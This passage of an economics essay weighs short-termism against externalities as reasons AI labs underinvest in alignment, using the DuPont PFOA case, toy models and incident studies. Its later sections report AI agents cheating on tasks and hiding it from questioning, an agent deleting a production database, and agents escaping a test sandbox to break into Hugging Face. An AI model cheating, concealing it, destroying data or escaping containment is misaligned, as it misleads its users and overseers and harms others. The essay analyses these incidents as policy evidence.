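They also doubt EY's evidence of short-termism. Between 1992 and 2019, EU listed companies paid out 58% of their net income in dividends and share buybacks, but only 13% after subtracting the money shareholders put in by buying newly issued shares. Economics and finance journals had published at least 75 empirical studies of short-termism since 2008, and about half found no evidence of it. Members of a European research network shared the main complaint, writing in the Oxford Law Blogs (2021) that the Commission had conflated companies' horizons with their objectives.

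The study's defenders replied with an open letter in March 2021. According to Board Agenda, the signatories included Paul Polman, a former chief executive of Unilever, and academics from around the world. Richard Howitt, a former member of the European Parliament, supported them in Board Agenda's *winning the case for sustainable corporate governance* (2021). He found it odd that critics cared more about how the study defined short-termism than about "its devastating consequences for our world". His response doesn't answer the critics' objection, because they deny that short-termism caused most of those consequences.

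An earlier statement by academics, *Corporate governance for sustainability*, contains a better defense. It argues that the same market pressure causes both kinds of damage, because directors who put shareholders first adopt the short horizon of financial markets and then neglect the environment, society and even their own company's future. If so, easing that pressure could help everyone. The argument may hold for some harms, such as accidents that follow when a plant postpones maintenance to save money. To show that it holds for most, the reformers would need evidence that companies free of market pressure treat outsiders better.

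The reformers wanted longer horizons, but their letter also backed mandatory due diligence, which requires companies to look for harm in their own operations and their suppliers'. The law the Commission proposed in February 2022 would also make companies liable to victims under certain conditions, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the second opinion of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2022). Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm even if EY was wrong about time horizons.

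The board named in that title, which checks the quality of the European Commission's impact assessments, had twice given this assessment a negative opinion. It found the description of the problem vague and saw no convincing evidence that businesses were failing to take sustainability into account. The Commission altered the proposal and answered that pressure from investors and consumers was helping but would not change every large company.

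### DuPont's decision in 1984

A company can pay heavily for old misconduct even if its managers were not short-sighted. Roe illustrates this with 1,000 hypothetical firms that each gain $1 million at the expense of outsiders. The authorities catch one of them, and it loses $50 million through fines or damage to its reputation. Together, the firms gain $1 billion and lose $50 million. Beforehand, each firm faced a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million, which is an expected loss of $50,000 for a gain of $1 million. Roe doesn't discount the penalty at all, so more patience would not change the decision. For the expected loss to equal the gain, the chance of getting caught would have to rise to 2%, or the penalty to $1 billion.

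In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists, 47% said that maximizing profit does not create significant negative externalities, and 30% said that it does. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) cites that survey, then examines how DuPont, a respected chemical company, may have profited from serious harm to others. Its evidence comes from thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits against the company.

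From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. Its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. By the early 1960s the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that it doesn't break down and builds up in human blood. In 1981 DuPont monitored the babies of seven pregnant workers who had handled PFOA, and two were born with eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the neighbors.

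In 1984 DuPont employees quietly collected local tap water, and tests found PFOA in it. Senior executives met that May to consider whether to stop using the chemical, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. The medical and legal departments favored stopping. The executives chose to carry on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, in 1984 dollars and discounted to that year:

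| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of people living nearby | $369 million |
| Cost of building and running the incinerator | $18.8 million |
| Penalties that DuPont later paid | about $100 million |

The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It counts only six diseases that an independent panel of scientists later linked to PFOA, and only among 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts. It leaves out all environmental damage. Even so, the estimated harm was almost twenty times the cost of the incinerator.

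Most of the penalties came decades later. In the mid-2000s DuPont settled a class action by local residents for a reported $107 million, promised health studies and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and paid the US Environmental Protection Agency $16.5 million. In 2017 it settled about 3,500 individual lawsuits for $670 million. The total exceeds $1.1 billion, but discounted at 9.8%, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984, it was worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. About $31 million of that comes from the 2017 settlement.

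In hindsight, skipping the incinerator was a mistake even for shareholders, since it saved them $19 million and exposed them to penalties worth five times as much. But the executives couldn't know whether DuPont would ever pay. Spending $19 million to avoid a $100 million penalty makes sense only if the chance of paying it is above 19%. Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's executives must have thought the chance was lower.

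They point to four pieces of luck for the victims. A farming family whose cattle were dying found a leading environmental lawyer, Robert Bilott, through a family connection. He obtained candid emails that DuPont staff had written without realizing a court could make the company hand them over. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used $70 million of settlement money to study residents' health, instead of dividing it up as lawyers usually do. If these four events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

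That figure probably understates the risk DuPont faced, because it covers only the way the truth actually came out. The truth might have come out in other ways, such as through an employee who went to the press. The 19% threshold also leaves out any business lost to a damaged reputation. Nobody has found a document in which the executives made this calculation. A memo of the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, though the memo omitted key facts about the chemical. The numbers show that polluting could have been a good bet for shareholders, but not that the executives saw it as one.

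Roe writes that the pollution paid off for short-term and long-term shareholders alike. That is true of the Teflon business as a whole, which earned far more than the penalties cost, but the decision to go without an incinerator paid off only for shareholders who sold before the market learned what DuPont had done.

### When liability fades with time

The largest settlement came 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales say the threat of lawsuits failed mainly because of this delay. Roe says the delay should not hide the fact that DuPont took the benefits while others suffered the harm.

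We can use their figures to estimate how much the delay mattered. If DuPont had allowed for the inflation people expected in 1984 but otherwise cared as much about 2017 as about its own time, it would have valued the later penalties at about $370 million and the cost of an incinerator running until 2013 at about $30 million. It would have built the incinerator if it thought the chance of paying was above 8%, instead of 19%. Executives who put the chance at 12% would then have built it only if they were patient, while executives who put it at 5% would not have built it even then. The people drinking the water would have wanted the incinerator however small the chance that DuPont would pay, because the chemical harmed them whether or not anyone sued.

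DuPont was at least still liable after the delay. Often a company isn't, and Roe gives three reasons. The company may have closed, gone bankrupt or merged by the time the harm appears. The cause may be impossible to establish, as when someone who breathed in asbestos decades ago also smoked. Or the legal deadline for suing may have passed. An AI lab could escape liability in similar ways. A young lab may no longer exist when the harm appears, and a victim of fraud may be unable to show which company's model the criminals used.

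Some scholars conclude from cases like these that companies discount distant harm too heavily. Roe replies that the companies are judging their own futures correctly, because they are less likely to pay for a harm that appears later. He therefore counts this decline in liability as an externality that grows with time.

To an outside observer, fading liability looks the same as impatience. If a claim has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, it has a 36% chance of surviving for 20 years. A firm that doesn't discount the future at all will therefore treat the harm as though it discounted it at about 5% a year. Having managers with longer horizons wouldn't change this, because the claim would still probably disappear before the firm had to pay.

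The distinction between impatience and externality affects whether reformers should focus on managers or the law. If impatience is the cause, shareholders lose money and can fix the problem themselves by changing how they pay executives. If liability fades, shareholders gain, and only the law can preserve the claim. Courts can also remove the advantage of paying late by adding interest from the date of the harm, and Shapira and Zingales propose redesigning the rules on such interest. So although they stress time and Roe stresses externality, all three agree that the firm should pay more.

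Companies can also create the delay themselves. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study exposure to PFOA, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When executives received a memo about PFOA in 1994, the copies were numbered so that staff could collect and shred them. A company that expects to last another century has as much reason to do this as one that thinks only about the next quarter, and perhaps more.

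### Harm that the firm will pay for in full

Greenfield and Partnoy imagine Boeing ten years before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, knowing the odds of the crashes and certain that it will bear the entire cost. The delay still matters because Boeing's investors require a return of roughly 10% a year, while governments can borrow at about 5% or less. A loss of $10 million in ten years is worth $3.9 million today at 10%, and $6.1 million at 5%. Boeing would therefore refuse a $5 million precaution that a government would buy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Limits of Aligning Corporate Law With Environmental and Sustainability Regulation* (2025) makes a similar point about green investment, which many private investors reject because they discount the future gains heavily.

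Greenfield and Partnoy call the gap between the two rates an additional externality. It isn't myopia in Stein's sense, since Boeing's own investors would refuse the precaution too. Whether it is an externality depends on whether money can fully compensate the victims. If it can, and Boeing pays in full, nobody outside the company is worse off. But no later payment could compensate the 346 people who died in the crashes.

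Roe agrees that society may care more about the future than markets do, especially about people not yet born, who have no say in today's decisions. But he wants governments to tax or regulate the harm directly, because a company that used the government's discount rate for everything would misjudge its ordinary investments.

### Executives who leave before discovery

Roe concedes that short horizons matter in one case. An executive may let the company pollute because they expect to collect a bonus on the early profits and leave before anyone discovers the pollution. The company eventually loses more than it gained, so its investors are harmed as well as outsiders.

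Roe blames the pay contract for this, not the stock market. A cash bonus for this year's profit tempts the executive even if the company has no traded shares, while stock that the executive must keep for many years removes the temptation. Shareholders should want executives to be paid in such stock, so giving shareholders more power over pay could help the environment.

An impatient manager doesn't always hurt outsiders, though. Roe and colleagues describe one manager who secretly has the company evade taxes, collects a bonus and leaves before the penalty arrives, and another who refuses to pay advisers this year for a scheme that would cut the company's taxes for years. Both put their own bonus ahead of the company's value, but the second leaves the public better off.

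Long-held stock discourages pollution only if the company will eventually have to pay for it. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time news of PFOA began to spread, the people who had been in charge in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. Stock that they could not sell for thirty years would have given them a reason to worry about 2017. But if they had believed that DuPont would never pay, the same stock would have let them share in thirty years of profit from the pollution.

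## How to tell the two causes apart

The way to tell myopia from an externality is to ask whether investors would want a lab to spend more on alignment, for the sake of their own returns, if they could see every dollar it spends and what each dollar achieves. If they would, managers have been cutting work that investors value, which points to myopia. If not, the missing work mostly protects other people, which points to an externality. Both causes are at work if investors would want somewhat more spending but far less than society needs, as with the lab in the earlier example, which spends $1 billion when its investors want $3 billion and society needs $5 billion.

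### What investors would have to know

Investors have to see both how much the lab spends on safety and what the spending achieves. If they see only the amount, managers may spend too much, as Bebchuk and Stole showed. For example, a lab that published only the size of its safety budget might pad it with uninformative tests. Investors who then asked for a smaller budget would be objecting to waste, and we would learn little about alignment from their answer.

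The question also assumes that outsiders learn nothing new. Shapira and Zingales calculated that in 1984 the incinerator was worth its cost to DuPont's shareholders only if the chance of paying penalties was above 19%. If DuPont had informed its shareholders by publishing its tests of the local tap water, the neighbors, their lawyers and the regulators would have read the results too, and the chance of paying would probably have risen well above 19%. Shareholders would then have wanted the incinerator, and an externality would have looked like myopia. A listed company can't tell all its shareholders something and keep it from everyone else, so real disclosure is also partly an internalizing reform.

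Even if informed investors clearly want more spending on alignment, that doesn't prove myopia. In a 2017 summary of the DuPont case, Shapira and Zingales listed three possible causes: myopia, bad internal governance and weak external constraints. If investors want more spending, weak external constraints can't be the whole explanation, but bad governance still could be. For example, managers may misunderstand the risk or have the wrong pay incentives.

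Stock options are one such kind of pay. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, so exercising it gains nothing once the market price falls below that. Armour, Gordon and Min point out in *Taking Compliance Seriously* (2020) that an executive paid only in options has no reason to care whether a bad outcome becomes worse. This discourages spending on safeguards even if the executive's horizon is as long as the shareholders', so lengthening the horizon wouldn't fix it.

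### A small model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two causes combine. Suppose a lab spends s billion dollars on alignment, which brings its investors a benefit of a·ln(s) and outsiders a benefit of A·ln(s), both in billions of dollars at present value. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so the second billion achieves as much as the third and fourth together.

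When spending is s, the last dollar spent brings investors a/s dollars. They want spending to rise until that return falls to one dollar, at s = a. The last dollar brings everyone together (a + A)/s dollars, so the socially optimal level of spending is a + A.

A myopic manager stops earlier than investors would, because each dollar of hidden spending has to bring investors h dollars of benefit to survive:

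h = (1 + πα₀/r)/(1 − π)

The factor h comes from Stein's equilibrium condition, and the symbols mean the same as before. The manager spends a/h. When π is 0.2, α₀ is 0.5 and r is 10%, h is 2.5.

The table compares a lab whose alignment work almost entirely benefits outsiders with one whose work mostly benefits its own investors. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | a = 1, A = 99 | a = 80, A = 20 |
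|---|---|---|
| Myopic manager spends | 0.4 | 32 |
| Informed investors want | 1 | 80 |
| Social optimum | 100 | 100 |
| Part of the gap that ending myopia closes | about 0.6% | about 71% |

Myopia is equally severe in both labs, since each manager spends two-fifths of what investors want. Ending it would close $0.6 billion of the $99.6 billion budget shortfall in the first lab and $48 billion of the $68 billion shortfall in the second.

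In this model, ending myopia can never close a larger fraction of the gap than the investors' share of the benefit. Even if myopia had cut spending almost to nothing, ending it would raise spending only to a, while closing the whole gap would take a + A. With h at 2.5, investors would have to receive about 63% of the benefit for ending myopia to close half the gap. Anyone estimating how much a horizon reform could achieve should therefore find out the investors' share before measuring the myopia.

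That limit depends on the logarithm. In the earlier example, investors received only a quarter of the benefit, yet ending myopia closed half the gap, because the benefit of further steps fell more steeply than a logarithm implies. Without knowing how quickly the returns to alignment work fall, nobody can calculate from investors' share exactly what percentage of the gap ending myopia would close.

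### Why each reform makes the other stronger

Suppose now that a government makes the first lab pay for all the harm its models do to outsiders. Its investors gain $100 for every dollar of benefit they used to receive from alignment work, since they also save what the lab would have paid out. The lab's spending, in billions of dollars, then depends on both reforms:

| | Outsiders bear their own losses | The lab pays for the harm |
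|---|---|---|
| Managers remain myopic | 0.4 | 40 |
| Managers serve long-run value | 1 | 100 |

A horizon reform alone raises spending to $1 billion, and an internalizing reform alone raises it to $40 billion. The two together raise it to the social optimum of $100 billion. Ending myopia multiplies spending by 2.5 whether or not the externality is internalized, adding $0.6 billion if it isn't and $60 billion if it is.

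The share of the gap due to myopia therefore depends on the order of the reforms. The horizon reform closes 0.6% of the gap if it comes first and about 60% if it comes second. People who blame myopia and people who blame externalities may disagree because they assume different reforms are already in place.

Investors also have much more reason to care about myopia once their lab pays for the harm. After subtracting what the alignment work would have cost, myopia loses them about $0.3 billion in value in the left column and about $32 billion in the right. Owners who had ignored the problem might then change how they pay managers.

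The small increase in the left column is still worthwhile for society. Because the benefit curve is logarithmic, multiplying spending by 2.5 always prevents the same amount of harm, so going from $0.4 billion to $1 billion prevents about $92 billion of harm, as much as going from $40 billion to $100 billion. The horizon reform therefore looks well worth its cost on its own, even though it closes so little of the spending gap. I would not rely on that result for real labs, because the curve assumes that the first dollars do the most good, and some research achieves nothing until a team reaches a certain size.

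### When the bill comes after the bonus

Myopia has this effect in the right-hand column only because liability takes years to arrive, so managers can collect their rewards before the lab pays for the harm. If the government instead taxed the lab in the same year for the harm it was likely to cause, cutting alignment work would immediately raise the tax bill and reduce that year's earnings. Even a myopic manager would then spend $99.4 billion.

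Armour and colleagues describe this problem in compliance programs, the staff, training and checks that keep a company's employees within the law. American prosecutors offer lower penalties to companies with effective programs, so shareholders have a reason to want one. But suppose a chief executive's shares vest over six years, and the company has a 5% chance of an investigation each year. The chance of an investigation is about a quarter over six years and nearly two-thirds over twenty. An executive who sells after six years avoids the later penalties, unless the share price already reflects a weak program.

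Share prices may not reflect the quality of a company's compliance, because companies disclose little about it. A hypothetical example from the same work shows why managers prefer to disclose little. One company in ten is risky, perhaps because it pays aggressive bonuses and barely checks its recruits. A risky company has a 50% chance of a $10 million penalty. An effective compliance program would cost it $600,000 and halve the penalty, for an expected saving of $2.5 million. A safe company has a 10% chance of the penalty and needs to spend only $200,000.

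If the risky company spends $600,000 and explains why, investors learn that it is risky, and its market value falls by $1.95 million. So a manager who will soon sell shares copies the safe companies and spends $200,000 on a program too weak to earn any reduction. This leaves shareholders $2.1 million worse off than the full program would have. A lab's managers might similarly underspend on alignment if they feared that a sudden increase would make investors think its models were unusually dangerous.

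### When the danger is near

Some proposals try to make investors more patient, so that they discount future losses less. This has a larger effect on more distant losses. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss of $1 billion in ten years counts as $386 million today. At 2%, it counts as $820 million, about 2.1 times as much. If the loss is three years away, the same change in rate raises the figure from $751 million to $942 million, only about 1.25 times as much.

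In the model, the amount investors want to spend rises by the same factor. Making the first lab pay for all the harm multiplies that amount by 100. The lower discount rate would do the same only for a loss about 61 years away. People who expect serious harm from AI within a few years therefore have little to gain from more patient investors.

Executives' short tenures also matter less when the danger is likely to come soon. If the yearly chance of an investigation were 30% instead of 5%, the chance of one within six years would be about 88%, and most executives would still hold their shares when it came.

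The pressure in Stein's model does not weaken in this way, because the loss comes only a year after the cut. A lab could therefore neglect work that investors can't see, even if it would pay off within a year. Making managers less concerned with today's share price, or letting investors see the work, could help even on a short timescale.

### Three imagined labs

Imagine three labs that each lack something an ordinary listed lab has. One has fully open books, so investors see all its alignment work and understand what it achieves. A single family owns another and will never sell. The third belongs to someone who also owns every other company in the world. Suppose that half of the benefit to outsiders goes to other companies and half goes directly to people. The model then gives these levels of spending, in billions of dollars:

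| Lab | a = 1, A = 99 | a = 80, A = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed lab | 0.4 | 32 |
| Fully open books | 1 | 80 |
| Owned forever by one family | 1 | 80 |
| Owner holds every company | 50.5 | 90 |
| Social optimum | 100 | 100 |

At the open lab, a manager can't make a cut to good work look like better business. Investors lower the share price by the value of the lost work, so the manager gains nothing. This holds only if share prices reflect what investors know. Stein notes that if some people trade on mood instead of information, managers who plan to sell their shares soon may see long projects as riskier than they are, and may avoid them even when everyone has perfect information. Opening the books also does nothing for the strangers whom the lab's models might harm, unless they can use the books to sue.

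The family lab spends the same amount for a different reason. Its spending may be hidden from outsiders, but it has no share price to protect. If the family hires a manager and judges them only on annual profit, the manager will have the same incentive to favor the short term that a share price creates. If the family runs the lab itself and cares only about its wealth, it will fund whatever pays off for it over the next century and nothing more. A family with a conscience might spend far more, but because of its conscience rather than its patience, since a family without one could be just as patient.

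Someone who owned every company would have a different reason to spend on alignment, because they would also bear the losses when one of the lab's models damaged a bank or a hospital chain. They would care less about alignment work that mainly wins customers from a rival lab, since they would own both labs. They would still not bear the harm to people's health, safety or savings, except where it reduced what those people could buy or produce.

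Large index funds are the closest real example of this third owner, and some scholars hope they will act as universal owners, restraining companies that harm the rest of the portfolio. Roe agrees that such funds have some reason to do so, but he thinks the reason is weak and comes from the breadth of their holdings, not their long horizon. When he wrote in 2022, index funds owned about 20% of the American stock market, and about half of the economy was in private firms. If the funds persuaded a listed company to give up a harmful but profitable activity, a private company could take up the activity instead. Shareholders with narrower holdings would also resist. Index funds today have no vote at a private lab such as OpenAI.

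### What each cause predicts

No real lab matches any of these three, so evidence has to come from changes and comparisons that people can observe. The two causes predict different things:

| Observation | Myopia predicts | An externality predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Investors get better information about the long-run payoff of alignment work | Spending rises | Spending hardly changes |
| Managers are about to sell shares | They cut hidden work | They have no new reason to cut |
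| A patient private owner buys a listed lab | Spending rises | Spending hardly changes |
| Courts become more likely to make labs pay victims | Spending hardly changes, as victims bear little of the harm | Spending rises |
| Investors learn that a lab has cut alignment work | The share price falls | The share price holds steady or rises |

The table assumes that each cause acts alone. If both are present, several of these changes should raise spending, and the size of each effect is more informative than its direction.

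Some evidence from companies in general supports the first prediction of myopia. In *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023) measured how far ahead companies' projects pay off. They found that companies with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved, while companies with short-term projects invested more when short-term information improved. For a lab, this suggests that credible evidence of what safety work will be worth in five years would relieve myopia more than a quarterly figure for safety spending.

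Differences between countries offer weaker evidence. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies from the 1980s, in which American executives ranked a higher share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. If myopia is the cause, the Japanese companies should have cut less of their hidden investment. But the two groups also differed in their banks, laws and much else, and a survey of objectives doesn't show what any company cut.

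Comparing different kinds of alignment work inside one lab may be more revealing. A myopic lab tends to neglect work that investors can't see, even if it would keep customers loyal, such as making an agent fail less often on rare tasks. An externality alone gives the lab no reason to neglect that work. It does give the lab a reason to neglect work that protects strangers, even when investors can see all the spending on it, while myopia alone does not. A lab that underfunds the first kind therefore looks myopic, and one that underfunds the second is probably leaving others to bear the harm. Finding that a lab favors visible safety work over hidden work is weaker evidence, since a lab with no interest in protecting strangers may still pay for a public display of concern to please regulators.

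Some evidence fits both causes equally well. Armour and colleagues predict that companies will invest more in compliance once the authorities have caught them, because they no longer have a reputation for safety to protect. They report that board compliance committees are most common in heavily policed industries such as banking, pharmaceuticals and healthcare. But a company that has paid one penalty may also expect more penalties, which would raise its spending even if its managers had never been myopic.

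Scandals can also mislead, because the public hears mostly about companies that got caught. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, employees opened accounts that customers had not authorized. The bank paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fines, and the Federal Reserve capped its growth. Armour and colleagues count this among the cases in which bad management hurt shareholders as well as the public, which seems right. But a gamble that ruins the one company caught can still be profitable on average, as in Roe's example of 1,000 firms. A fair comparison would have to include the companies that took the same risk and were never caught.

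## Alignment work that benefits the lab's own investors

Myopia is most plausible as the cause of underinvestment where alignment work improves what a lab sells. A company that uses an AI agent to write software will pay more for one that doesn't fake its test results. Stein's model applies only to work that shareholders would want if they could see it, and they would probably want work that prevents this faking.

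### Who gains from alignment work

| Alignment work | Who gains most | Can investors see it? | Would informed investors pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making products reliable | Customers and the lab | Not the spending, and the results only slowly | Yes, as far as customers pay for it |
| Preventing incidents that cost the lab | The lab and the possible victims | Hardly, because success means that nothing happens | Yes, up to the lab's own expected loss |
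| Research that rivals can copy | The whole industry and the public | The results, once the lab publishes them | Only a little |
| Preventing rare catastrophes | Nearly everyone | Hardly, because success means that nothing happens | Only for the part of the loss that they would bear |

Myopia can best explain a shortage of reliability work and incident prevention, because both are profitable for the lab but hard to see. It explains less well a shortage of research that rivals can copy. Suppose a lab could spend $50 million on a training method worth $20 million to each of five labs, including itself. The method would be worth $100 million to the industry, but the lab's own investors would get back only $20 million, so they would refuse to fund it. They might agree if the lab could keep the method secret long enough to win customers with it, though its rivals' models would then stay less safe.

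The same piece of work can appear in several rows. A method that stops a coding agent from ignoring instructions may please customers, prevent a lawsuit, help any rival that copies it and make a catastrophe slightly less likely. If the extra revenue from customers and the savings from avoiding a lawsuit cover the method's cost, investors will want it, and everyone else will get some protection for free.

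Company filings offer a rough check on this sorting, because American securities law makes listed companies disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings made before and after each one. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They left out the risk for 42% of fraud incidents, most of which involved someone misusing a system at the expense of a stranger.

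These figures suggest that companies expect to pay for failures of their products but not for damage to the public. They aren't conclusive, because Allmendinger and colleagues knew what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. Their sample also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the incident databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

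### Cheating as a product defect

AI agents sometimes cheat by finding a shortcut to apparent success instead of doing the task. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's rates with others reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

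| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Few businesses would leave an agent to work alone if they knew it cheated in half its runs, so a high cheating rate is a product defect as well as an alignment failure. These models' low rates show that labs can largely fix the problem.

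*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of their 475 runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Anthropic's two models cheated less than OpenAI's three, the reverse of the order at the top of Gray Swan's table. The models and tasks were different, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which lab is more careful in general. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a lab trains its models, including alignment training, and not just on how capable they are. If so, labs can reduce cheating by spending money on training.

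Customers may take a long time to notice that a model cheats. In the institute's tests, neither asking models whether they had cheated nor reading their written reasoning revealed every case. A lab that cuts work to reduce cheating therefore saves money now and loses customers later, as in Stein's model. With the earlier illustrative numbers, a manager would keep hidden spending only if each dollar brought investors at least $2.50, and so would cut $100 million of this work even if it would have brought them $200 million.

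That is the best case for myopia, but the table doesn't prove it. A model that cheats often may be cheaper to run, and some customers may prefer to pay less and check the work themselves. A lab may also have tried hard to fix the problem and failed. If the worst labs improve now that investors can compare them on the new tracker, that won't prove they were myopic, because customers can read the tracker too. If customers start to avoid models that cheat, even a lab that was never myopic will have a new reason to spend money on fixing the problem.

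### When clients pay for the accidents

In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss for the platform and its customers.

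Nikita Tsoy models this kind of situation in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to its model to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers and the provider doesn't. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each client separately over the price of access. The clients decide how much safety training to add, and finally compete for customers. Each client's cost of serving one more customer is

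c = a + b/(k + nᵝ′)ᵝ

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost of accidents when the effective amount of safety data is 1. The amount of the client's own safety data is k, and the amount of the provider's is n. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as safety data grows. The exponent β′ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fits each client's task less well.

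Competition pushes the clients to invest because a client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The client counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained none. Suppose there are five clients, their services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and β is 1. By Tsoy's formulas, each client then ends up with about 53% more effective safety data than would maximize the industry's total profit. Adding rivals doesn't always increase investment, though, because it also leaves each client with less business over which to spread the cost of safety.

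The provider may invest too little in safety training because it can't collect the full value. The training helps every client at once, but the provider has already paid for it by the time they bargain over the price, and the clients keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider charges by subscription and captures half the gain, β′ is 0.5, and the clients also do some training of their own. The provider then chooses only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximize the industry's profit. The clients would be better off jointly paying it to do more, but separate bargaining doesn't produce that deal.

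In this model, nobody is short-sighted and no spending is hidden, but the provider still underinvests because part of the benefit goes to its customers. This is an externality, though one between businesses that already trade with each other. An unreliable product alone is therefore weak evidence of myopia. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only lower-impact errors that become predictably rarer as safety data grows.

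### What incidents have cost labs

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the attack, which the state calls "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its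 safeguards and published technical and independent reports. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm they say ChatGPT did to children and adults.

The suits' eventual cost to OpenAI is unknown. An order to give up profits could be expensive even if Hugging Face lost little, because the amount would depend on what OpenAI gained. The suits already expose investors to a risk that better safeguards might have avoided.

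In some older cases, a company paid a large settlement and also changed its behavior. In early 2021 a court approved Meta's $650 million settlement of a privacy case in Illinois, and eight months later the company stopped using face recognition on Facebook. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like this to pressure from courts, regulators and the press rather than to the company's own disclosures. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the sample, so investors who rely on filings will miss most of them.

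### How share prices respond to AI incidents

Event studies estimate what investors think an incident will cost a company. Researchers calculate the abnormal return, which is the company's share return over a few days around the news minus the return expected given how the wider market moved.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value, especially for smaller companies. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. That order fits the myopia explanation, since investors reacted most to the defect that customers would notice first.

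A much smaller study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), covers five American firms and reports an average abnormal return of −21.04%. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) estimates an abnormal return of about −0.89% for cyber incidents at listed firms. A single bad case can heavily affect an average over five firms, so the smaller loss is a safer guide to an ordinary incident. Even a 0.89% loss would be $8.9 billion for a company worth $1 trillion, although the same incident would probably cause a smaller percentage loss at such a large company.

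Investors also seem to care about how well a lab's customers manage AI. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) measured returns for American companies outside the technology industry from the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 to ten trading days after. The fifth of companies with the worst earlier ratings for environmental, social and governance practices had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth had about +1.0%. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social ratings, particularly those for privacy and data security.

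Analysts revised their earnings forecasts similarly for the two groups, but option prices suggested that investors had become more worried about large losses at the poorly rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for bearing AI risk. If so, companies that use AI have a reason to pay labs for safer AI, as the clients do in Tsoy's model. But the ratings measured how companies were run before ChatGPT existed, not how safely they later used it.

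None of these studies isolates frontier labs, and doing so would be difficult because OpenAI has no listed shares and Anthropic's have traded only since November. Another difficulty is that AI news about one company can move its whole industry, as Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns. If an incident at one lab pulls down the index researchers use for comparison, the lab's own loss will look too small.

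Even a perfect event study would measure only the loss to shareholders. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Tianqi Jiang and others that share prices react less to an incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. A small fall in the share price may therefore mean that investors had already priced in the risk, not that they expect the incident to cost the company little.

### Whether commercial pressure is enough

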